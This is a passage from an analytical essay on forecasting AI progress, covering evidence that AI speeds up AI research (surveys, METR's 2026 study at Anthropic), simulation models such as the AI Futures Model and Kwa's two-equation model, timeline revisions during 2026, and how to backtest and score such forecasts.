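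Surveys avoid the problem of forbidden tools but depend on people's judgement of their own work. METR's *Featured Research* describes an early 2026 survey in which 349 technical workers estimated how AI had changed the value of what they produced. The median answers ranged from 1.4-fold to 2-fold, depending on the question. The median for speed was 3-fold, but METR (2026) expects speed to overstate value. People can finish many small tasks faster without producing much more value.

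The same workers estimated the gain at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027. If the ECI rose 14 points between the first two dates, the value of their work rose about 3% per point, which is a fifth of the threshold. However, most of these workers don't do frontier AI research, and they estimated the 2025 figure from memory.

### The laboratories' own figures

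Companies report larger gains. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 at Anthropic reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold, according to a thread quoted by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong. wunan didn't believe these figures, because participants in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

The later 4-fold figure for Mythos Preview is hard to interpret because "productivity" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test, in which Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its current situation and having no AI but technical staff who all did four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. It considers a gain of that size very unlikely. One guess in the online discussion was 1.55-fold, or just under 3% per ECI point.

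METR has also criticised how Anthropic collects such figures. Its review of the company's February 2026 risk report recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. The survey covered only 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR (2026) would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because other tests, including its own, indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key areas.

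Records of merged code don't depend on anyone's opinion, but the effect on research output has to be inferred from them. Anthropic's staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. As a simple illustration of this kind of argument, suppose coding always takes half of a researcher's time and each 1% increase in code raises research output by about 0.5%. An 8-fold increase in code then multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

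The argument fails if the additional code is wordier or less useful than code from before 2025, and Kwa assumes it isn't. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and only Claude checked the mathematics.

There is some evidence on particular research skills. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of cases, up from 50% for systems released in 2025. AI systems also tend to beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging. Neither result can be converted into a percentage per ECI point.

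### METR's study at Anthropic

METR had far better access from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data on how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the resulting report of 5 November at length, the evidence included scores for unreleased systems, training compute by area, spending on AI agents, staff numbers and about 15 interviews. The researchers also saw historical data on algorithmic efficiency, which outsiders do not otherwise have for any leading company.

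The main result is a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 in Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration and estimated that AI use accounts for about 80% of it. Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and that fully autonomous contributions are still secondary.

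In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees using the best internal system estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

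METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 reported earlier in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer systems that Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi's author notes that someone who looked only at public systems could still describe the record as steady progress with one jump at Mythos. This may be why Epoch AI's index, which relies on public systems, showed no similar change by September 2026.

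The public can't check most of this. METR submitted a roughly 100-page report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised an analysis by the company.

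The redactions don't suggest that Anthropic made METR soften its findings, although the company had an obvious interest in controlling the text shortly before selling shares. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, including an unwelcome one. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thinks the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration.

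The choice of baseline is a more serious weakness. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 20% higher than the rate METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

A temporary boost from new training methods is another possible cause. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, had earlier argued that progress across the industry sped up in 2024, at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with coding. He suspected that companies were rapidly expanding methods that had started with a very small share of compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out for Anthropic, because a company can shift compute from one method to another while the total grows as before. METR could examine this possibility because it had data on compute by area, but readers can't see what it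 found.

### Does the study contradict the September calibration?

A doubled pace does not contradict Cunningham and colleagues, who did not find self-sustaining acceleration two months earlier. Their condition for it concerns what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing, and at Anthropic they have been growing fast. A company that runs many more AI agents on many more chips can speed up its research even if the feedback is far below the threshold. If spending on agents then levels off, the pace stops rising and, if ideas keep getting harder to find, eventually falls.

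METR's numbers can be put into the same terms. Suppose half of the earlier rise in the index came from training compute, which has kept growing at the same rate. For the total to rise 1.9 times as fast, better methods must have contributed 2.8 times as much as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, then without it the total would have risen 1.18 times as fast, and methods would have contributed 1.36 times as much. AI therefore roughly doubled the speed at which methods improved.

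If λ is 1, doubling that speed takes twice the research effort, an increase of less than 5% for each of the 16 points that Cunningham and colleagues used. If λ is one half, effort must have risen more than 4-fold, or about 9% per point. Anthropic's internal systems are probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make both percentages lower. On these assumptions, METR's study supports the September conclusion that AI has sped up research considerably, but by less than a self-sustaining acceleration requires.

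The employees' polls suggest a stronger recent effect. An increase from a 6-fold to a 12-fold gain would meet the 15% threshold if the two systems were less than 4.5 points apart and the whole gain counted as research effort. Anthropic's systems currently improve by 4.5 points in about two months, so the answers, taken at face value, come close to the threshold. If labour is a third of research costs, the systems would have to be less than 1.5 points apart to meet the threshold, which is unlikely.

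METR also saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute, experiments or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This is important evidence against a low σ, because if σ were low, a shortage of experiments should already be visible at a company with so much AI labour. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in its final assessment.

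### A short history to fit

AI's contribution to AI research was too small to measure before 2025, so decades of earlier data contain almost no information about ε<sub>RC</sub>, though they can help estimate the return to research and the response of capability to better methods. For ε<sub>RC</sub>, modelers have less than two years of data, mostly from one company and largely based on people's estimates of their own productivity. Even the evidence for acceleration is limited, because Anthropic fitted its earlier trend line to only eight systems.

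Very different models can match such a short record. In one, each ECI point makes researchers 9% more productive without limit. In another, the gain stops at 4-fold because people still have to do the remaining work. Both reproduce a 4-fold gain after 16 points, but after another 16, the first gives a 16-fold gain and the second still gives 4-fold. Benchmark scores from before 2025 would not help choose between them, because both models predict almost no feedback in those years.

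A modeler should therefore estimate the strength of the feedback from evidence outside the historical trend, and show how the forecast changes across the plausible range. The best evidence would come from a trial that randomised access to AI systems inside a company. It would have to cover whole research projects, because a trial on single coding tasks misses the time spent waiting for experiments and lets developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. Companies could also publish the share of research spending that goes to running AI. If progress stayed fast after that share stopped growing, this would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration than another year in which AI use and benchmark scores rise together.

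## Simulation models: assembling the parts into dated forecasts

A dated forecast needs an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, equations for compute, efficiency and research effort, starting values for each, and a level at which to stop. A simulation calculates how the variables change over the next day or month and repeats this until they reach that level. Six such models published since 2020 gave central dates from 2027 to 2050, for milestones that are similar but not identical.

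### What turns a model into a date

The Jones equation describes rates of change. To get a date from it, a modeler has to add a threshold, a future path for every input that comes from outside the model, and a probability distribution over the unknown parameters.

The threshold might be the effective compute at which AI could do a certain job. An error in this threshold shifts the forecast date more when effective compute grows slowly. A threshold that is 1,000 times too low makes the forecast three years too early if effective compute grows 10-fold a year, and ten years too early if it grows 2-fold a year. The modeler therefore needs to project how chips, staff and money will change over time, and that projection assumes something about government policy even if nobody states it.

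Most forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation to produce the distribution. A computer draws each uncertain number from a range, runs the model, records the date and repeats this many times. The median is the date by which half of the runs have reached the threshold. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the AI Futures Project's current model, includes a personal forecast by Eli Lifland, who helped build the model. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The gap between the last two dates is so long partly because, as the AI Futures Project explains, compute and staff grow more slowly in the later years of its projections, so the same uncertainty about the threshold covers many more years.

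### Thresholds taken from the human brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train the human brain, whereas Moravec had considered only the brain's operating speed. Cotra also projected algorithmic progress and converted it into additional training compute. Her median forecast for the arrival of "transformative AI", with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

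Forecasters used the brain to set a threshold when AI systems were too weak to provide one. But nobody can test such a threshold before the event, and judges could argue for years about whether AI's impact matched that of the Industrial Revolution. The approach also doesn't model how better AI speeds up its own development.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) added that process. It kept the brain-based requirement for full automation but let AI take over research gradually. Davidson divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated the gap between the effective compute AI would need to do 20% of them and the amount it would need to do all of them. As systems cross this gap, their work adds to research effort, which raises effective compute through a Jones-type equation.

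Davidson's own settings gave a median of 2040. Compute and efficiency then grew faster than he had expected, and according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, updated figures move the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The median moved by about a decade without any change in the model's structure, which is a reason for caution about the first forecast. However, measuring inputs separately lets readers see which numbers were wrong and replace them.

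Epoch AI's *GATE* also bases its requirement on the brain, and gives a date of 2034 with median parameters. It adds the loop from economic output to investment in chips. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that these models accurately describe what happens after AI has taken over all AI research.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published a timelines model alongside its AI 2027 scenario. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI as productive as a company whose programmers all matched its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. The simpler of its two versions used METR's time horizon as its benchmark instead of the brain. It extrapolated the 80% horizon to the date when it would reach a length that each forecaster considered sufficient, then adjusted that date for AI's help with research.

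The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to two curves. On one, each doubling of the horizon took the same time. On the other, each took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T<sub>0</sub>, the time needed for infinitely many doublings on the second curve is

T<sub>0</sub> × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10 × T<sub>0</sub>

With the model's central value of 4.5 months for T<sub>0</sub>, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at one second. The threshold hardly matters either. Raising it from one month of work to ten years delays the forecast by 31 months if the doubling time is constant, but by less than nine months on the accelerating curve. On that curve, the forecast depends mainly on the assumed 10% reduction in each successive doubling time, which no measurement had established.

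Critics concentrated on this curve. One fitted two accelerating curves, with three parameters each, to METR's 11 data points. Both fit about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. The original simulations had also kept the 10% fixed, so the published ranges left out one of the model's most influential uncertainties. The model also failed at retrodiction. When the critic ran it backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, whereas one of the modelers had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

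The project accepted some of these points and revised the model. It still defends an accelerating curve, arguing that if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, the horizon has to become infinite at some date. This is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show that it has begun or how fast it will be.

The project also found faults in its own 2025 model, which assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the Jones equation with β above zero, the extra growth fades. A programming error also affected how AI's contribution rose between the present and the threshold. With median parameters and an accelerating horizon, the corrected model moved the forecast date for the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. A smaller effect of AI on research accounts for about two of the five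 years. Adding experimental compute, which the old model left out, accounts for about one year, as do slower growth in compute and staff and revised parameter values.

### The AI Futures Model

The corrected version, released in December 2025, is the AI Futures Model. It tracks in three stages how far AI can automate and accelerate software research. The first ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which also matches the best human at choosing experiments and learning from them, a skill the project calls research taste. In the last stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

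Separating coding from taste matters because faster coding alone eventually runs into a shortage of compute for experiments, while better taste gets more value from each experiment. Whether taste can sustain an acceleration on its own depends on whether it improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case it doesn't, and each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

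The model has no separate variable for data, on the assumption that data will improve in proportion to algorithms. It also leaves out the automation of chip design and the wider economy. For his published forecast, Lifland moved the model's median about a year and a half later because he expected unknown mistakes and thought data might be a bottleneck.

### Kwa's model as a worked example

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a much smaller model in about 15 hours. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* sets it out in two equations:

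dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))<sup>α</sup> × C<sup>ζ</sup> × S<sup>1−β</sup>

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E<sub>half</sub>))

S is algorithmic efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The first equation is a Jones equation in which labour and compute together make up research effort. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to each, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the second equation, the logistic curve σ turns effective compute, C × S, into f. E<sub>half</sub> is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how fast automation spreads from there.

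The term 1/(1 − f) is the speed-up in labour. Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the tasks so quickly that they never hold up the work, and that it can't help with the rest. If AI does 99% of the tasks, the same staff can do 100 times as much work.

To estimate a date by hand, start with f at 37.5% in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range of 25% to 50%. Take 1/v as 2.85, the middle of his range of 1.5 to 4.2. Let efficiency grow 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so that effective compute grows 13-fold. Inverting the logistic curve gives the required increase in ln(C × S):

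2.85 × (ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.375/0.625)) = 2.85 × (4.60 + 0.51) = 14.55

Effective compute has to grow about 2 million-fold. At 13-fold a year, this takes 14.55 / ln 13, or about 5.7 years.

| January | Automated share | Speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37.5% | 1.6-fold |
| 2027 | 60% | 2.5-fold |
| 2028 | 78% | 4.6-fold |
| 2029 | 90% | 10-fold |
| 2030 | 96% | 23-fold |
| 2031 | 98% | 55-fold |

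The share passes 99% around September 2031, about a year before Kwa's median of late 2032 (the same note also gives mid-2032). The constant rates leave out the speedup in research from automation, which would bring the date forward. They also leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas and a slowdown in inputs, both of which would delay it. Kwa expects the slowdown to begin in 2029, when staff growth falls from 100% to 10% a year and compute growth starts a long decline.

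Running both equations with the middle value of every range gives a date around the start of 2033. In that run, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year until 2029, because the help from AI nearly makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Growth falls to about 5-fold a year by the early 2030s. Almost all of the delay therefore comes from the assumed slowdown in chips and hiring.

Automation doesn't make up for this slowdown because α is only about 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's ranges. At that value, a 100-fold speed-up in labour makes research about 2.6 times as fast if compute stays the same. But Kwa expects compute growth and automation together to raise research output 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035.

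Kwa's ranges are educated guesses based on other models and on asking colleagues. The two parameters that matter most are β and 1/v. Changing only 1/v in the hand calculation moves the date from the start of 2029 to the middle of 2034. Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible, since AI automated very little research before 2025.

### Thirty-three parameters or eight

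The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Kwa's has 8. Kwa's main complaint about the larger model is its sensitivity to the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. According to Kwa, changing this factor could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the factor, so he leaves the time horizon out and estimates the automated share directly.

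A large model can overfit, and its readers also struggle to find the assumption that produces the answer. One such assumption in the AI 2027 model was that diminishing returns could be ignored, and the model's builders had not noticed they were making it.

But cutting parameters doesn't remove the assumptions behind them. In Kwa's model, the automated share can approach 100% but never reach it. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI can eventually do all of the coding. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but 100% is also a choice. If the hand calculation used a ceiling of 105% and nothing else changed, AI would do all of the research after 4.0 years, sooner than it reaches 99% in the original version.

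How labour and compute combine is another fixed choice. Kwa multiplies them, so unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. The AI Futures Model makes them slightly harder to substitute (a median ρ of −0.15, in the notation of the previous section). Kwa replies that this matters little because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period. With equal weights, 100 times the labour would raise research effort 10-fold in his model and 6.8-fold in the other. This supports his argument for the years up to 99% automation, but the gap would widen in a longer forecast.

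Some questions require the additional detail. Kwa's model treats coding and research taste as one skill, so he doesn't use it to predict how fast AI would improve after replacing human researchers. The AI Futures Model can represent a company that has excellent automated coders but whose progress is limited by experiments or a lack of good ideas. Its builders can also vary one of these bottlenecks and see how the results change.

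In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland described a similar trade-off in the AI 2027 scenario. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out specific hypotheses is valuable even if a particular one is unlikely. That is a good reason to use detail to explore what might happen, but it doesn't justify a narrow range around the resulting date.

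| Model | Output | Main inputs | Source of threshold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | Training compute, efficiency | Compute to train a brain | No feedback from AI to research |
| Davidson | Share of research tasks automated | Training and experimental compute, labour | Brain, with a gap from 20% to 100% | Threshold doesn't use AI performance |
| *GATE* | Automation and economic output | Compute, research, investment | Brain | No supply or quality of data |
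| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder | Compute, research labour | Time horizon | Ranges left out the shape of the curve |
| AI Futures Model | Coding, research and general milestones | Compute, experiments, labour, research taste | Time horizon at first | More parameters than the data can determine |
| Kwa | Share of AI research automated | Compute, labour | A chosen share, such as 99% | Treats all research skills as one |

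Kwa's model and the larger one give similar dates, which he takes as a sign that the conclusions still hold in a simpler model. They do hold under his particular simplifications, but he borrowed some of the larger model's estimates and approximated its path for compute after 2030, so an error in those numbers would affect both forecasts. The small model is the better starting point for estimating when AI will take over most research, because a reader can check every step and see that the answer depends on two poorly known numbers. The larger model is more useful for comparing what might happen afterwards.

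### Revisions between April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the medians for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR had introduced version 1.1 of its task set, new systems had continued the fast trend since 2024, and both forecasters now assumed that the horizon was doubling about every four months, where they had previously assumed 5.5 months.

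Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. His forecast therefore shortened because of both the trend in the data, which others can measure again, and his own impression of a new system, which they can't.

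By August, the team wanted to depend less on this kind of threshold. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. As alternatives, they added the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and they gave uplift the most weight.

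A simple version of the uplift method has three parameters. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2-fold, the uplift of an automated coder at 20-fold, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 (the part that AI adds) at five months. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

The threshold matters much less here than in the time horizon method. Raising it from 20-fold to 32-fold, the full model's median, adds only three and a half months. The starting value, current uplift, matters more. If it were 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date would move to spring 2030. A company could measure current uplift now, so this method is an improvement even though today's estimates rely heavily on staff surveys.

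Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admits that the forecasters may have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. Since one person guessed the inputs to all three methods, the methods' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

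### The revision of November 2026

In November, METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasts far more than any earlier evidence that year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the fastest, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. Even Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

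They reached this view with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Reported gains in labour keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's share of automated tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| The gain from each ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

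The last method keeps the model and its parameters but discards every run that doesn't match the new estimate. When the forecasters also required runs to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the date moved later, because that implied a slower rise than in most of the remaining runs.

Filtering, a standard way to update a forecast, assumes that the right explanation is among the runs. Suppose that before the report there was a 10% chance that the model lacked an important cause, such as a temporary boost from a new training method. Suppose this cause would produce the observed acceleration 30% of the time, while the model as it stands produces it 4% of the time. After the observation, the chance that the model lacks the cause rises to about 45%. The acceleration is therefore evidence against the model as well as for its fastest runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong,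 including in parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusions.

The other methods don't settle the question, because most of them also depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of fast scenarios who thought the redacted report was "missing too much". Cotra, now at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence. The workplace records that Naam analysed cast doubt on whether the time horizon corresponds to useful research, but they are weaker evidence against METR's finding about Anthropic.

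Even readers who accepted the report disagreed about how much to change their forecasts. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He pointed out that small differences in acceleration change the date a lot. His estimate fits the evidence better than a firm expectation of 2027, because the model behind the most detailed calculation had just failed to predict the acceleration.

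### Dates that depend on policy

All of these dates are conditional forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* states that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. An older date and a newer one may therefore differ partly because of what the forecaster assumed about such delays.

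Suppose governments stopped all growth in compute from January 2027, but efficiency still grew 5-fold a year. In the hand calculation with Kwa's model, the date for 99% automation would move from September 2031 to the middle of 2034. The true delay would be longer, because researchers would also have less compute for experiments than they had expected. The August version of the AI Futures Model simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, partly so that its builders can study policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

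To get an unconditional probability, a forecaster also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 35%. A headline that reports the 60% without its condition is wrong even if the technical model is perfect.

The chance of a slowdown may be the harder part to estimate. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that politics, the economy and culture increasingly shape AI progress, and that methods which work for technical trends either can't predict these factors or give the wrong answer. For example,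 extrapolating the growth of compute can't predict whether two governments will agree to slow it.

Forecasts can also influence the policies they depend on. Lifland and colleagues used their new dates to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that call succeeded and no superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, the missed date wouldn't show that the technical forecast was wrong. But forecasters could excuse almost any miss this way unless they say in advance what would count as a substantial slowdown, such as a specified cut in the growth of training compute.

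## Backtests and scored forecasts

Forecasters have to choose the data, the comparison and the scoring rule in advance, as well as what would count as a miss. Analysts who choose these after seeing the outcome can make almost any model look good, often without meaning to.

### What a fair test requires

A backtest must exclude all information from after the forecast date, and deleting later systems from a table isn't always enough. Epoch AI estimates all the scores in its capabilities index together, so a 2023 system's score depends partly on benchmarks that appeared later. A modeler backtesting a forecast from 2023 should therefore recalculate the scores using only the results available at the time.

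A model's errors on the later period mean little unless they are compared with those of a simple baseline, such as a trend line or the last observed value. An error of 5 percentage points is good if scores rose by 40 points, but bad if they rose by 2. The forecast also has to specify its target precisely, including the benchmark version, the success rate and the tools the system may use.

The scoring rule matters most for rare events. The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, considers a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. It would take 50 years on average to occur, and until then people who say "about 0%" have the better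 record. If it happens in the fiftieth year, the total Brier score is 0.98 for someone who always said 2% and 1.00 for someone who always said 0.01%, which is almost no difference. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened, shows a clear difference, with totals of 4.9 and 9.2.

### Forecasts of other technologies

The largest tests of this kind come from outside AI. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They treated each year in turn as the present, fitted six proposed laws to the earlier data, and compared the predictions with later costs.

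In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time. In Wright's law, cost falls with experience, by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well without using production data, because production also grew roughly exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, both laws predict a 20% fall every three years. Only Wright's law implies that a government could make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, but a good record for one law is hardly evidence against the other. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two laws' forecast errors mostly had the same sign and a similar size.

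A third law, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later data. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison as a case of overfitting. A model of AI progress that includes both compute and research effort could overfit in the same way, because those inputs have also risen together.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far a forecaster can trust a simple trend. Their forecast starts from the latest cost and adds the average yearly change, measured in logarithms. If K² is the variance of the random yearly shocks, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

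K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of past yearly changes used, and calculating them requires m + 1 years of data. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in estimating the trend. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that variance by τ².

| Years ahead (τ) | Squared error with m = 5 | Squared error with m = 20 |
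|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × K² | 1.05 × K² |
| 5 | 10 × K² | 6.25 × K² |
| 20 | 100 × K² | 40 × K² |

For forecasts five years ahead, quadrupling the length of the historical record reduces the typical error (the square root of these figures) by only about a fifth. Even an unlimited record would leave a squared error of 5 × K².

Farmer and Lafond checked the rule with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using five yearly changes for each forecast. Errors grew with the forecast horizon τ much as the rule predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. With one additional parameter for these runs, the rule matched the errors at almost every horizon.

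This is good evidence for simple exponential trends, but it only partly applies to AI. The researchers started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to remove. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest in the set, fell about 2.3-fold in an average year, and a typical shock was about the same size. METR's time horizons have recently grown about 10-fold a year, far faster than any of these costs fell. Errors also kept shrinking as the researchers raised m to 16, which implies that the old trends were fairly stable, and AI forecasters can't assume that theirs are.

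### Predicting benchmark scores

Most backtests in AI try to predict benchmark scores from compute. David Owen did this in 2024 for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that he succeeded in predicting the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. Compute is therefore less useful for predicting when a particular ability will appear than the combined score suggests.

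In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predicted each system's performance from a summary of its other benchmark scores instead of from compute. Three numbers per system captured about 97% of the differences between systems. They fitted curves to 47 smaller systems and predicted how 30 larger ones would perform on tasks that others had called emergent. These predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute, because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute. The same approach predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker systems.

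The researchers also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them in September on 20 newer systems, including the largest Llama 3.1, and the predictions held up. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, in which they had already seen the data when they chose the tasks and the cutoff between small and large systems. The method can save an evaluator from running an expensive test, but it can't predict when an ability will arrive, because it needs an existing system's scores on other tests.

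Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 systems into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. Some methods predicted scores directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a summary of benchmark results or an Elo rating, which comes from people choosing the better of two answers. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared, in percentage points) for the best systems across six benchmarks.

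| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Summary of benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted well because, among leading systems, it stands in for compute, better methods and better data. That helps prediction but not explanation, since a formula based on the date gives the same forecast whether or not compute keeps growing. The ranking is weak evidence about long forecasts because few systems counted as the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months.

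The researchers then made forecasts for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted 54% for agents with simple supporting software and 87% for agents with the best available. The 33-point gap is larger than any error in the table, so a judge who ignored the supporting software could call the same result a success or a failure. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they expected agents to match the expert baseline around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Such a wide interval is appropriate given the lack of data, but it means that hardly any result this decade could count against the method.

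### The frozen Marin forecast

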